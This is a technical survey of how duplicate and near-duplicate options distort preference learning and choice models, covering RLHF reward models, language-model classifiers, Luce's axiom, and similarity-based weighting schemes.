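Adding a duplicate can provably change which response the standard method ranks first. In the example used to prove this, three groups of annotators make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. Each group follows its own Bradley-Terry model, so the population is a mixture of Boltzmann models. The groups tend to rank three responses a-b-c, c-a-b and b-c-a, respectively. The win totals are 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. Adding an exact copy of c changes them to 2.04, 2.14 and 1.91, which moves b ahead of a.

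Many developers take a majority vote among annotators before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this ranks responses by their number of majority wins. In the first example, A would still rank first, because it wins a majority against every other response however many copies of C there are. Majority voting doesn't help in the counterexample, where majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Each response has one majority win, and adding a copy of c gives b a second.

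### Weighting responses by how distinctive they are

To remedy this, Procaccia and colleagues give each response a weight and multiply every comparison by the weights of its two responses. They treat responses as points in a space, where nearby points represent similar texts. A response's weight is the fraction of the space occupied by its Voronoi cell, the region closer to it than to any other response in the data.

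In their illustration, the space is a square with sides of length 1, and the responses are at three of its corners. The table shows the weights before and after they add a near-copy of the response at (1, 1).

| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| Near-copy at (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The near-copy takes almost all of the original's weight because it lies between the original and most of the square. The two points together have a weight of 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone, and the difference shrinks to zero as the copy moves closer to the original.

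The proof that this method is robust assumes that no annotator's reward changes faster than some fixed rate across the space. A near-copy then has nearly the same win rates as the original and shares its weight, so adding one barely changes the training loss. Because of the penalty on large scores, the loss curves upwards around its minimum, so a small change in the loss changes the scores only slightly.

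The weighted method ranks responses by their average win rate against the others, with each opponent weighted by the size of its cell. If A, B and C each have a weight of 1/3, splitting C's weight between two copies leaves the weighted win rates at 63% for A and 60% for B. But if C's cell covers more than 40% of the space, B comes first even without any copies. The ranking no longer depends on how many times C appears, but on how much of the space lies nearest to C. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only for a given way of representing responses and measuring distance, so the designer still has to decide which responses count as close.

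A stable reward model can still be wrong about what people want on average. Procaccia and colleagues prove that when annotators differ, no method can reliably recover the average reward from pairwise choices, even with only two responses and unlimited data. Suppose everyone in one population values response b above response a by 0.69. In another population, half the people value b above a by 6.9, and the other half value a above b by 0.69. Both populations choose a in a third of comparisons, but b's average lead is 0.69 in the first and 3.1 in the second.

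### "Describe Paris"

Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The team trained neural networks on two datasets, one of which contained extra near-copies, and compared the average scores for descriptions focused on each topic.

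With the standard method, romance had the highest average score in the original dataset, but art had the highest once the near-copies were added. With the weighted method, the averages were roughly the same in both datasets. This held for several choices of the space used to calculate the weights.

The test, in which no human made any of the choices, shows that the problem can arise in a trained neural network as well as in an idealised calculation. It doesn't show how common the problem is, and Procaccia and colleagues say they chose the case to make it visible. Ordinary answers to this prompt might not divide so sharply by topic, and the effect of near-copies also depends on the annotators' preferences.

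The theory also assumes that every pair is compared many times, whereas each description in the test appeared in only one comparison, as is common in practice. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one option, although some groups could still be near-copies of each other.

### Choosing from more than two responses

Wanqiao Xu and colleagues raised a related concern in 2023 in *RLHF and IIA*, using the example of "dog", "cat" and "feline". They found that duplicates cause much more trouble when annotators choose from three or more responses.

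Suppose 60% of people like one kind of message, 40% like another, and nobody distinguishes between messages of the same kind. If a choice set contains two messages of the popular kind and one of the other, people choose them with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A reward model that assumes constant odds will score the less popular message higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. Tuning then pushes the language model towards the kind of message that most people like less, which is the perverse incentive in the paper's subtitle.

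In the simulations, the language model initially produced the popular kind of message 80% of the time. After training on pairs, it consistently produced the popular kind, but after training on larger choice sets, it consistently produced the other kind. In sets of four that contain both kinds, about 66% of the messages are of the popular kind on average, but people choose that kind only 60% of the time. The reward model therefore gives messages of the popular kind a lower reward than messages of the other kind. This error doesn't arise with pairs, because a pair that contains both kinds has one message of each. Direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model, gave the same results.

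This finding about pairs is consistent with Procaccia and colleagues' result. Copies can reverse a ranking based on pairs only if there are at least three kinds of response, and here there are only two kinds of message. A popular message wins 50% of its comparisons with popular messages and 60% with unpopular ones, while an unpopular message wins 40% and 50%. The popular kind's average win rate is therefore 10 percentage points higher whatever the mix.

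Xu's team also trained a reward model on answers to "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 gave concise answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, who chose an informative answer about 70% of the time. With one answer from each model per query, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. With one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers per query, it picked the preferred answer less than half the time, worse than random guessing.

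The team suggests that turning each choice into several pairwise ones might help, but counting the chosen answer as beating each of the other three doesn't. In the 70% of queries where a GPT-4 answer is chosen, it beats the GPT-3.5 answer once, while in the other 30%, the GPT-3.5 answer beats three GPT-4 answers. GPT-3.5 therefore averages 0.9 wins per query against 0.7 for GPT-4, so the reward model would still score GPT-3.5 higher. Asking annotators to rank all four answers would avoid the error, because those who like informative answers would put all three GPT-4 answers above the GPT-3.5 one.

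### When copies gain probability

Some training methods have the opposite problem, even with pairs. Inclusive learning uses the language model's log-probability for a message as its reward, and is meant to make the model produce each kind of message as often as people prefer it. Suppose again that 60% of people prefer the first kind. The method makes each message of that kind 1.5 times as probable as each message of the second. If there are 10 messages of the first kind and 100 of the second, the model produces the first kind only 15/(15 + 100), or 13%, of the time. Xu's team proves that another method, sequence likelihood calibration, fails in the same way.

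They expect these methods to favour long answers, because there are more ways to phrase a long answer than a short one. Standard RLHF doesn't have this particular bias, because different wordings of an answer split the probability it had before tuning. If the wordings have the same score, tuning multiplies each wording's probability by the same factor.

### Learning similarity from choices among three

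Choices from larger sets cause problems for the Boltzmann model, but they also contain information about similarity that pairwise choices lack. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study a probit model with correlated utilities. They prove that infinitely many combinations of average utilities and correlations fit any given pairwise probabilities, but choices of the best of three responses are enough to determine both.

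A developer who collects such choices therefore needs to change the model as well as the data. The proof excludes exact duplicates because it assumes that the difference between any two responses varies from person to person. The correlated model improved predictions of individual preferences on several real datasets, but that is a different goal from ignoring copies.

### Doing without a single score

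Another approach is to train the language model directly on the pairwise win rates. A maximal lottery assigns each response a probability of being produced, so that no other assignment would beat it more than half the time on average. In the example with A, B and C, it always produces A, because A beats every other response 70% of the time.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tests this with synthetic preferences over three options, R, B and G. When only R and B are available, RLHF almost always produces B, which most people prefer. When G is added, RLHF almost always produces R. The maximal lottery produces B in both cases.

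Maximal lotteries don't require a measure of distance between responses, but Halpern and colleagues note that these lotteries are immune only to exact copies. A near-copy can change the lottery no matter how close it is to the original, so Procaccia and colleagues' weights offer a guarantee that maximal lotteries lack.

### When the reward model is too simple

The results on win rates assume that each response can be scored independently, but a real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, so changing one score changes others. In 2024, Luise Ge and colleagues showed that a reward model that is linear in its features can contradict a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy explain how near-copies make this possible in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026).

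Suppose everyone slightly prefers a near-copy to the original response, but people disagree about every other pair. Because the two responses have nearly the same features, a linear model must give them almost the same score, and their order hardly affects the training loss. The disputed comparisons between less similar responses therefore determine which features the model rewards. If those features favour the original, the model scores it above the copy that everyone prefers.

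Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible models can fail too, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks. The mistake in these constructions does little harm, since the two responses are nearly identical. They propose changing the data. Under some further assumptions, a linear model's ranking matches unanimous preferences if the differences between compared responses are all the same size and are spread evenly across all directions. Copying a response makes the data less even, because it repeats the directions of that response's existing comparisons.

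## Do language-model classifiers split probability among duplicate options?

A language model can be used as a classifier, which gives each option in a list a probability and picks one. A bank might use one to decide which team should handle a customer's message. Software then acts directly on the result, for example by passing the message to a person if no option reaches 80%. Duplicate options can therefore do harm by changing which option ranks highest, or just by lowering the top option's probability.

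Interest in these classifiers, often called decision models, grew after the company TypeSafe announced one named Jev in September 2026. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (Rastogi and Saravia, 2026) mentions a public leaderboard with about 150 similar models. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) shows how to make a decision model from an ordinary language model. The prompt labels the options A, B, C and so on. The network processes the prompt once and gives each letter a score, z, for how well it would continue the text. A softmax over the listed options then turns the scores into probabilities.

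This is the Boltzmann model with scores in place of rewards, so the odds between two options depend only on their scores. But the network calculates the scores after reading the whole list, so adding an option can change the scores of the others.

In earlier classifiers, options could also lose probability to duplicates that weren't on the list. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, found that a correct answer such as "computer" loses probability to "PC" when the model spreads probability over everything it could write. Restricting the softmax to the listed options removes competition from unlisted duplicates, but duplicates on the list still compete with each other.

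### Five paraphrases of a wrong answer

In *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (November 2026), Farjan Ahmmed and Izaz Ahmmed Tuhin tested how rewordings of a wrong option affect accuracy. They took 100 queries, each with one right option and three wrong ones, and added up to five paraphrases of one wrong option. Laya-421M, a model with 421 million parameters, was right 88% of the time on the original lists, 87% with two paraphrases, 70% with three and 56% with five.

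In one query, a customer asks about the interest rate and annual fee on a credit card. Laya assigned a probability of 91% to the right option and 3% to "ATM locator". When the list included five paraphrases of "ATM locator", the probability of the right option fell to 17%.

Luce's rule can't explain a fall this large. Five exact copies with unchanged scores would have left the right option at 79%, still far ahead of any other. Instead, the original "ATM locator" rose from 3% to 58%. Adding options raised the probability of an existing option, which violates regularity.

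If adding exact copies of an option leaves the scores unchanged, it can lower the top option's probability but can't change which option comes first. So if accuracy falls, either a paraphrase scored higher than the original wording or the scores changed.

The length of the list may also matter. When Ahmmed and Tuhin replaced the wrong option with several distinct, narrower options, Laya's accuracy fell to 77%. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports that decision models' answers also depend on the order of the options, and more so when there are more options.

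### Why rescaling confidence doesn't help

The usual way to correct overconfident probabilities is temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same positive number T. This doesn't change which option scores highest, so Laya's accuracy with five paraphrases stayed at 56% with the value of T that Ahmmed and Tuhin fitted (1.11).

Temperature scaling can't properly restore the lost probability either, because the temperature required depends on the number of copies. Suppose the right option has a probability of 90% and a single wrong option has 10%. Adding five exact copies of the wrong option reduces the right one to 60%. A temperature of 0.55 brings it back to 90%, but would raise it to 98% on the original list.

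### Subtracting the logarithm of the number of copies

Ahmmed and Tuhin propose a correction that depends on the other options:

adjusted score of i = z(i)/T − ln c(i), where c(i) = Σ S(i, j)^γ.

S(i, j) is the similarity between options i and j, and it equals 1 when they are identical. The sum covers the whole list, including i itself. Similarities below a threshold, usually 0.5, count as zero. The exponent γ reduces the effect of partial similarity. The sum c(i) is the effective number of copies of option i.

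Subtracting ln c(i) from a score divides its exponential by c(i), so the correction has the same form as LESS, which divides by summed similarity. In the example, each of the six identical wrong options has c = 6, so together they count as one option and the right option returns to 90%. Paraphrases are less similar than exact copies. If the six wrong options are paraphrases with a pairwise similarity of 0.93 and γ is 2, each has c = 5.3, so together they count as 1.13 options and the right option gets 89%.

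The analyst has to divide by the temperature T before subtracting ln c. If the order is reversed and T = 2, six exact copies still count as about 2.4 options.

### Centring the embeddings

The correction requires a measure of similarity between options. Ahmmed and Tuhin use the cosine of the angle between the options' embeddings, which are long lists of numbers in the network that represent each option's meaning in context. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

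Embeddings from one network tend to point in roughly the same direction, whatever they represent. In Laya, the average cosine was 0.98 between paraphrases, but also 0.80 between distinct options. With a threshold of 0.5, the correction would treat nearly everything as a duplicate. The standard remedy is centring, which means subtracting an average embedding from each one before comparing them. The choice of average turns out to be important:

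| What is subtracted | Cosine between paraphrases | Cosine between distinct options |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| The average of the options on this list | 0.19 | −0.29 |
| A fixed average from lists without duplicates | 0.93 | 0.46 |

Averaging over the current list fails because the duplicates dominate the average. Adding five paraphrases of one option to a list of four means that six of the nine options have the same meaning. Subtracting the average removes most of what those six share and leaves the small differences in wording. Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix this, because with a similarity of 0.19 (and γ = 1) the six would still count as about three options.

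The fixed average doesn't change when duplicates are added. It puts paraphrases and distinct options on the correct sides of the threshold, although 0.46 is uncomfortably close to the 0.5 cutoff. But better detection barely improved Laya's answers. In a version of the test that used the fixed average, accuracy with five paraphrases rose from 56% to 57%.

### Which models the correction helps

Ahmmed and Tuhin distinguish two sources of failure. The first is crowding in the final softmax, where each copy of an option adds a term to the sum. The log correction is designed to correct this. The second arises inside the network, where attention lets the text of one option affect the scores of the others.

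They tested three models that handle the options differently. They say Qwen3-0.6B-RLCD scores each option separately, Laya processes all the options together, and Jeva-4B processes them separately and then compares them in several more layers. The table shows accuracy on requests to a virtual assistant (CLINC150) and on messages to a bank (Banking77). Each figure is based on 100 queries.

| Model and dataset | Original list | Five paraphrases added | With log correction | With retraining |
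|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, CLINC150 | 96% | 57% | 74% | – |
| Qwen3, Banking77 | 75% | 43% | 51% | – |
| Laya, CLINC150 | 88% | 56% | 56% | 74% |
| Laya, Banking77 | 93% | 69% | 69% | 72% |
| Jeva-4B, Banking77 | 30% | 11% | 12% | – |

The correction helped only Qwen3. With three paraphrases on CLINC150, it raised Qwen3's accuracy from 63% to 87%, but on the original Banking77 lists it lowered accuracy from 75% to 72%.

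The explanation for Qwen3 is less certain than the result. If the model scored each option separately, paraphrases could win only by scoring higher than the original wrong option, and the correction would help by discounting all of them. But the prompt Ahmmed and Tuhin print for this model lists all the options together, so if they used it, the options could have affected each other's scores here too.

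In Laya, the paraphrases distort the scores before the softmax. In 32 of the 100 queries, five paraphrases pushed the wrong option's score above the right one's, by 1.19 on average. The correction can lower the score of an option with six versions by up to ln 6, or 1.79, and in 26 of the 32 queries the gap was no bigger than that. It still fixed none of them, because the right option's embedding had also become similar to the paraphrases. In those queries the right option had an effective number of copies of 6.6, against 5.2 for the wrong one, so the correction lowered the right option's score more.

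To remedy this in Laya, Ahmmed and Tuhin blocked attention between options and retrained a small set of added parameters, less than 0.1% of the model's size. This raised accuracy with five paraphrases to 74% but lowered it on the original lists from 88% to 78%, probably because comparing options directly is useful when they are distinct. They therefore use the retrained version only when two options on the list share enough vocabulary, which kept accuracy on the original lists at 88%.

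The headline figures don't show that this switch lowered scores on lists with paraphrases. It sent every such list to the retrained version, which scored 81% with one paraphrase and 80% with two, while the unmodified Laya would have scored 88% and 87%. The switch might also miss a paraphrase that shares no words with the original. The 95% intervals for the main comparison, 46–66% and 65–82%, overlap slightly.

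On OpenDecisions, a harder set of questions, none of the three models exceeded 41% accuracy even without paraphrases, and the log correction changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. Nobody has yet tested retraining on Jeva-4B.

Blocking attention between options doesn't remove crowding by itself. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) propose a network that processes the options separately until a small final stage compares them, which guarantees that their order doesn't affect the result. But a softmax can still give each copy of an option its own share of the probability, even when order has no effect.

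### A pre-registered test of Jev

TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's architecture, so outsiders can only study its answers. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied them in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, using 299,463 calls to the service in October 2026. They fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis code before the first measurement.

For each text, they first found the wrong label to which Jev gave the highest probability. They asked Jev to choose between that label and the right one, then added a third option and measured how the log-odds between the original two changed. If the odds were constant, the change would be zero, but Jev's answers vary between identical calls, so they repeated the calls and subtracted the variation between repeats from the squared change. They also balanced the order of the options.

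The table covers the 573 texts from Banking77 and CLINC150 for which both labels had at least a 5% chance. The typical shift is the root mean square across texts, and the average shift is calculated from lists with the new option last.

| Added option | Typical shift in log-odds | Average shift towards the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic label | 0.20–0.23 | 0.05 |
| Random label from the same dataset | 0.20–0.21 | 0.03 |
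| Label similar to the right one | 0.26–0.31 | 0.01 |
| Label similar to the wrong one | 0.24–0.32 | 0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong one | 0.43–0.52 | 0.36 |

Every kind of added option shifted the odds by more than chance would. Even the off-topic labels, which took at most 0.1% of the probability, shifted them by a factor of about 1.2. Jev rounds its probabilities to the nearest 0.01, which could distort the odds of unlikely labels, but the results were similar when the wrong label had a probability of at least 10%.

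Jev nearly solves the bus problem for paraphrases. On average, adding a paraphrase of the wrong label lowered the right label's probability only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas Luce's rule predicts a drop to about 49%. The paraphrase took its share almost entirely from the wrong label, but it got only about a third of their combined probability. Rajput and colleagues count this uneven split as a departure from elimination by aspects, Tversky's model, although the model allows an uneven split if the original wording has features that matter more.

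The distortion grew with the length of the list. When the padding was off-topic labels, the typical shift rose from 0.26 with four options to 1.02 with 255, and accuracy fell from 85% to 81%. When the padding used the dataset's own labels first, and unrelated ones only after those ran out, the shift with 255 options was 0.80. A bank that tunes an 80% threshold on one list therefore can't rely on that threshold for a longer list.

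Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option kept the odds almost constant, with typical shifts of no more than 0.02. But picking the option with the highest "yes" probability was right 8.7 percentage points less often than letting Jev choose from the list.

Rajput and colleagues also tested Kev-4B, an open model that scores each option on its own. Its odds between the original labels barely changed, but adding a paraphrase of the wrong label lowered the right label's log odds against the wrong label and its paraphrase combined by 0.56, close to the 0.69 that Luce's rule predicts. Because its odds stayed nearly constant, Kev-4B had the bus problem, in which a duplicate takes probability from the dissimilar option. Jev avoids most of this problem because its scores depend on the whole list, but that dependence also lets irrelevant options change the odds.

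### What the results say about people

Neither study included human subjects, so neither is evidence about how people treat similar options. The tasks also had right answers, unlike a listener's choice between Debussy and Beethoven. If a paraphrase changes a classifier's answer about a credit card, that change is an error.

Jev's response to a label similar to the wrong one looks like the similarity effect in people, but similar patterns can have different causes. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested 12 language models by changing the context rather than adding duplicates. The models' choices shifted in the same directions as people's. A theory of human choice also predicts changes in how much each feature of an option matters, but only a quarter of the combinations of model and context showed them.

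The studies show that a softmax at the end of a network doesn't determine how the network treats duplicates. They also give a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for people in experiments on similar options, since the models have their own patterns of response to the list. Rajput and colleagues did not compare the models with people choosing from the same lists, and leave that to future work.

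## What should count as a duplicate?

Every correction for similar options depends on deciding which options are alike. Debreu saw in 1960 that this decision could make Luce's axiom untestable. If a listener picks Debussy 3/7 of the time when two Beethoven recordings are also available, an analyst can say that there were three options and the axiom held. If the listener picks Debussy 3/5 of the time, the analyst can say that there were two options, Debussy and Beethoven, and the axiom still held.

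Splitting options is even more dangerous than merging them. If an analyst treated "driving when one bus is running" and "driving when two buses are running" as different options, and did the same for every other option, no two choice sets would share an option. There would be no odds to compare across sets, so the axiom would hold whatever people chose.

In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) examine the same move in defence of other axioms. One of their cases is Amartya Sen's polite guest, who never takes the largest slice of cake. The guest takes the small slice when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice when there is also a large one. This breaks a basic consistency condition, because removing a slice the guest didn't take changes the choice. A defender can reply that taking the medium slice and leaving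 a larger one is a different option from taking the medium slice and leaving only a small one. The condition then holds, but only because the two sets no longer share any options.

Baccelli and Mongin call saving an axiom by redescribing the options logically trivial, and ask defenders to develop their redescriptions into theories with consequences of their own. That attempt can fail, as it does for the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between lotteries. They find that theories of regret and disappointment can keep the axiom the paradox threatens or reproduce the puzzling choices, but not both.

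If the analyst merges the two Beethoven recordings before seeing the choices, the axiom predicts odds of 3:2 for Debussy against Beethoven whether the shop has one Beethoven recording or two. This prediction could be false, and to test it the analyst needs a criterion for merging that doesn't depend on whether the axiom holds.

### Five possible criteria

The table applies five criteria to four pairs of options. The colour-conscious rider in the second row wants a red bus on half the days and a blue one on the other half, and takes the train if the only bus is the wrong colour.

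| Are these duplicates? | Same physical description | Same average reward | Same reward-relevant features | Same perceived features | Interchangeable in choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue bus, commuter ignores colour | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Red and blue bus, colour-conscious rider | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Car and bus, commuter likes them equally | No | Yes | No | No | No |
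| Equally good paths left and right of an obstacle | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The last column gives the answers that a choice model needs, because the point of merging options is to predict what people choose.

Physical identity is too strict a test for duplicates, since any two objects differ in some way. Even otherwise identical objects can differ in position. In an experiment that Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues report in *Context effects in similarity judgments*, people didn't choose two spirals of the same size equally often, possibly because one was always in the middle of the row.

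Equal reward is too loose a test for duplicates. *Debreu’s choice model* has a version of this problem, because it treats options as similar when they are close in desirability. Merging only options with exactly equal rewards also makes the predictions unstable. If a commuter equally likes four ways to travel, including the bus, they count as one option and each gets 25% of trips. If the bus then improves by 0.01 units of reward, it becomes a separate option and its share jumps to 50%.

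For the colour-conscious rider, treating the two buses as duplicates gives a worse prediction than leaving them separate. This rider takes the train half the time when only a red bus runs, but never when a blue bus is added. With both buses running, Luce's rule predicts that a third of trips will be by train, or half if the buses are treated as duplicates.

*LESS is More* uses reward-relevant features in its first step. It argues that trajectories with the same features are practically equivalent, because the features include everything that affects the reward. This approach gives the right answer for both pairs of buses, but it treats the left and right paths as duplicates if only length and safety affect the reward.

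Perceived features distinguish the two paths, but different people may perceive different features. Rubinstein and Salant give the example of a red triangle, which one person may think of as a triangle and another as a red object. It is also unclear whether noticing a feature that differs is enough to make two options distinct. A commuter can see that one bus is red and still ignore the colour when deciding how to travel. Asking people which options look alike may therefore reveal differences that don't affect their choices.

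Gul and colleagues avoid this problem with their swap test, which uses only choices, so whether two options are duplicates depends on the choice rule rather than the objects. But the test isn't enough by itself to identify duplicates, however many choice sets the analyst has. Suppose a commuter follows Luce's rule and values a car, a bus and a train equally. The train's share is 1/2 when the only alternative is the car, and it stays at 1/2 when the bus replaces the car, so the car and the bus pass the test. Under the Boltzmann model, every pair of options with equal rewards passes.

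Their other condition is that adding a duplicate leaves the shares of unrelated options unchanged. For this commuter, adding the car to a choice between the bus and the train cuts the train's share from 1/2 to 1/3, so this condition correctly rules out the car and the bus as duplicates. It isn't enough by itself either, because adding an option that nobody wants doesn't change any shares.

Together, the two tests answer Debreu's worry, because people's choices can fail them. But they require experiments with several choice sets, and they can't be applied to an option that nobody has yet been offered. A robot that has seen only one demonstration can't run them. Analysts usually have to guess from the options' features which ones people would treat as interchangeable.

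### Features that affect similarity but not reward

*LESS is More* allows for features that affect similarity but not reward. Its example is a person who cares only about efficiency but still treats the paths to the right of an obstacle as similar.

Random utility models explain how this can happen. Suppose a person has no lasting preference for left or right, but leans right on some days and left on others, depending on where other people are standing. The average weight on "right" is zero, so the side doesn't affect the average reward. But the weight varies, so all the right-hand paths become more or less appealing together. Mixed logit produces correlated errors in the same way.

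A feature can also affect rewards without making options more similar. If everyone dislikes long paths to the same degree, length affects the reward but adds no correlation, so two paths don't compete more closely because they are the same length. A list of features that predicts rewards perfectly may therefore be the wrong list for measuring similarity. This is the risk in the robot simulation where people judged similarity partly by a path's average position, which the robot didn't record.

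*LESS is More* suggests comparing whole trajectories if the features are in doubt. That would separate left from right, but it would also separate two arm movements that differ only in the position of the robot's elbow, which the person may not care about or even notice.

### From three options to one

Once the analyst has chosen the features, the bandwidth determines how many options the model effectively counts. Suppose two buses are one unit apart in feature space, a car is five units from each, and all three have the same reward. The table uses the Gaussian kernel from LESS, scaled so that identical options have a similarity of 1. Each option counts as 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to all three options, including itself, and the second column shows the total of these counts.

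| Bandwidth | Effective number of options | Car's share | Extra reward that would raise the car's share to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 33.3% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 44.5% | 0.22 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 47.0% | 0.12 |
| 2.5 | 1.8 | 44.8% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 36.9% | 0.54 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 33.6% | 0.68 |

As the bandwidth grows, the model goes from treating the options as three to treating them as one, with no correction at either extreme. In between, the car's share peaks at just over 47%. It stays below 50% because any bandwidth wide enough to merge the buses almost completely also starts to merge the car with them.

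### Can choices reveal the bandwidth?

The last column of the table shows why an analyst can't estimate the bandwidth from one choice set. If commuters drive half the time, every bandwidth can fit that perfectly if the analyst chooses a suitable reward for the car. The analyst would conclude that people value the car 0.69 units more than either bus with a bandwidth of 0.2, but only 0.12 units more with a bandwidth of 2.

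LESS reduces to the Boltzmann model when there are only two options, so an analyst can estimate the rewards from pairwise choices whatever the bandwidth, then estimate the bandwidth from larger sets. One larger set may not be enough. In the table, bandwidths of 1 and 2.5 give the car almost the same share, the first because people still partly distinguish the buses and the second because they partly merge the car with the buses. Replacing one bus with an equally good tram, 2.5 units from the other bus and five from the car, would show which bandwidth is right, because the car's share would be 34% with a bandwidth of 1 and 41% with a bandwidth of 2.5.

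The demonstrations a robot sees often lack this kind of variation. If a robot always watches people in the same room, each path's summed similarity is a fixed function of its features. A neural network that can learn any reward function can then include the whole correction in the reward, and will fit the demonstrations equally well at any bandwidth. The mistake appears when someone moves the obstacle, because this changes the summed similarities but not the learned reward. A simpler reward function, such as one that depends only on length, can't include the correction so easily, but the estimated bandwidth then relies on the assumption that nothing else affects the reward.

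A single bandwidth also depends on the units of measurement. Recording distance from the obstacle in centimetres instead of metres makes that feature count a hundred times as much towards the distance between two paths. Each feature needs its own scale, so the analyst has to estimate more numbers from the same choices.

### Does each pair have a fixed distance?

Using any bandwidth means assuming that the distance between two options is the same in both directions and in every choice set. People's similarity judgments don't always fit this assumption. In 1977 Tversky reported that people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. A distance can't represent this asymmetry, and LESS requires a symmetric similarity measure. The asymmetry disappears for exact duplicates, but it could matter when one near-duplicate is much better known than the other.

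Tversky also reported that similarity depends on the other options. He asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. They tended to choose Sweden over Hungary when the third country was Poland, but Hungary over Sweden when it was Norway. He proposed that people group the countries and then pay more attention to the features that distinguish the groups.

This result may partly be the bus problem in another form. Norway can take choices from Sweden without changing how similar anyone thinks Sweden is to Austria. Asking people to rank all three countries removes this competition. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication, by Evers and Lakens in 2014, with a mixed outcome. According to Yearsley and colleagues, Evers and Lakens found the effect when people chose one country, but not when they combined the results of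 their ranking tasks. The sorting experiment with Israel and England has a similar weakness. England can be paired with only one country, so people could switch its partner to France even if they judged every pair of countries to be as similar as before.

Yearsley and colleagues suggest that the effect is hard to replicate because an attraction effect works against it. In two experiments with 210 people each, they asked which of three shapes was closest in size to a target. One shape was larger than the target, another was smaller by the same amount, and the third varied in size. When the third shape was about as close in size to the target as the other shape on its side (larger or smaller), it took choices from that shape. When it was clearly further from the target, that shape gained choices. The second experiment, which used lines in random positions, showed this pattern only when the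 third line was longer than the target. In that case, people also chose two identical lines about equally often, which supports an even split between exact duplicates.

*Similarity in context* (Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt, 1997) gives better evidence against a fixed distance. In the experiment, 58 students saw a standard shape and chose which of two others was more similar to it. The shapes varied in angle, size and colour. If each shape had a fixed distance from the standard, the students' choices would form a consistent ranking. Instead, 33 of the 58 made circular choices, usually choosing B over A, C over B and A over C, when about 15 would be expected to do so by chance. They tended to judge each pair on the feature where the two shapes differed most. However, the researchers adjusted the shapes until each student gave the three features about equal weight, and pilot tests without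 this adjustment found no circular choices.

Another of their experiments shows how a new option can change which features count. Shapes A and B had lines of the same thickness, and C was the same as B except that its lines had a different thickness. When students saw all three shapes together, they rated A as more similar to B than to C, by 274 to 224 on a 550-point scale. When they saw the pairs separately, the ratings were almost equal, at 265 and 259. The students seem to have given little weight to the matching thickness of A and B until they saw a shape with a different one. In the same way, two buses may seem more alike once a car is available, because the fact that both are buses starts to count.

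These effects are hard to capture with any fixed measure of distance, but they may be small in practice. When Goldstone and colleagues varied one of three faces, choices between the other two shifted by about two percentage points, whereas Tversky had reported differences of 40 points. A fixed distance is probably a reasonable approximation when every choice set varies in the same features, and least reliable when a new option introduces a feature that nobody had considered.

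### Weights that resist near-copies

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, take the distances as given and ask how to share out weight among the options. Their main application is combining the tasks in an AI benchmark into one score, where a group of similar tasks can count for too much. They propose five conditions:

- Positivity: every option gets some weight.
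- Symmetry: if rearranging the options leaves all the distances between them unchanged, options that trade places have equal weights.
- Clone fairness: options that are very close together get nearly equal weights.
- Continuity: moving every option slightly changes each weight only slightly.
- Locality: adding a near-copy barely changes the weights of options more than a set distance away.

The Voronoi weights proposed for reward models fail clone fairness, since a response and its near-copy can get very different weights.

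Class continuity is a stronger condition than locality, and it seems natural. It requires a cluster of near-copies to have about the same total weight as a single option would have in its place. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that this conflicts with symmetry and clone fairness. Suppose the options are a car and three buses very close to one another. With only one bus, symmetry would give it a weight of 1/2, so class continuity gives the three buses about 1/2 between them. If the buses are equally far from one another, and all the same distance from the car, each gets about 1/6.

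Suppose that two of the buses are red and almost identical, while the third is blue and slightly different from them. Class continuity makes the red buses count as one, so the blue bus gets about 1/4 and each red bus about 1/8. These weights hold however similar the blue bus is to the red ones, as long as the red ones are much more similar to each other. The blue bus can therefore be almost identical to a red bus and still get twice its weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep clone fairness and give up class continuity.

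Their construction works like a vote. Every point in the space within a radius r of at least one option has one vote, which it divides equally among all the options within that radius. The weight of option x is its share of the votes:

w(x) = (1/V) · ∫ 1/N(z) dz, with the integral running over all points z within r of x.

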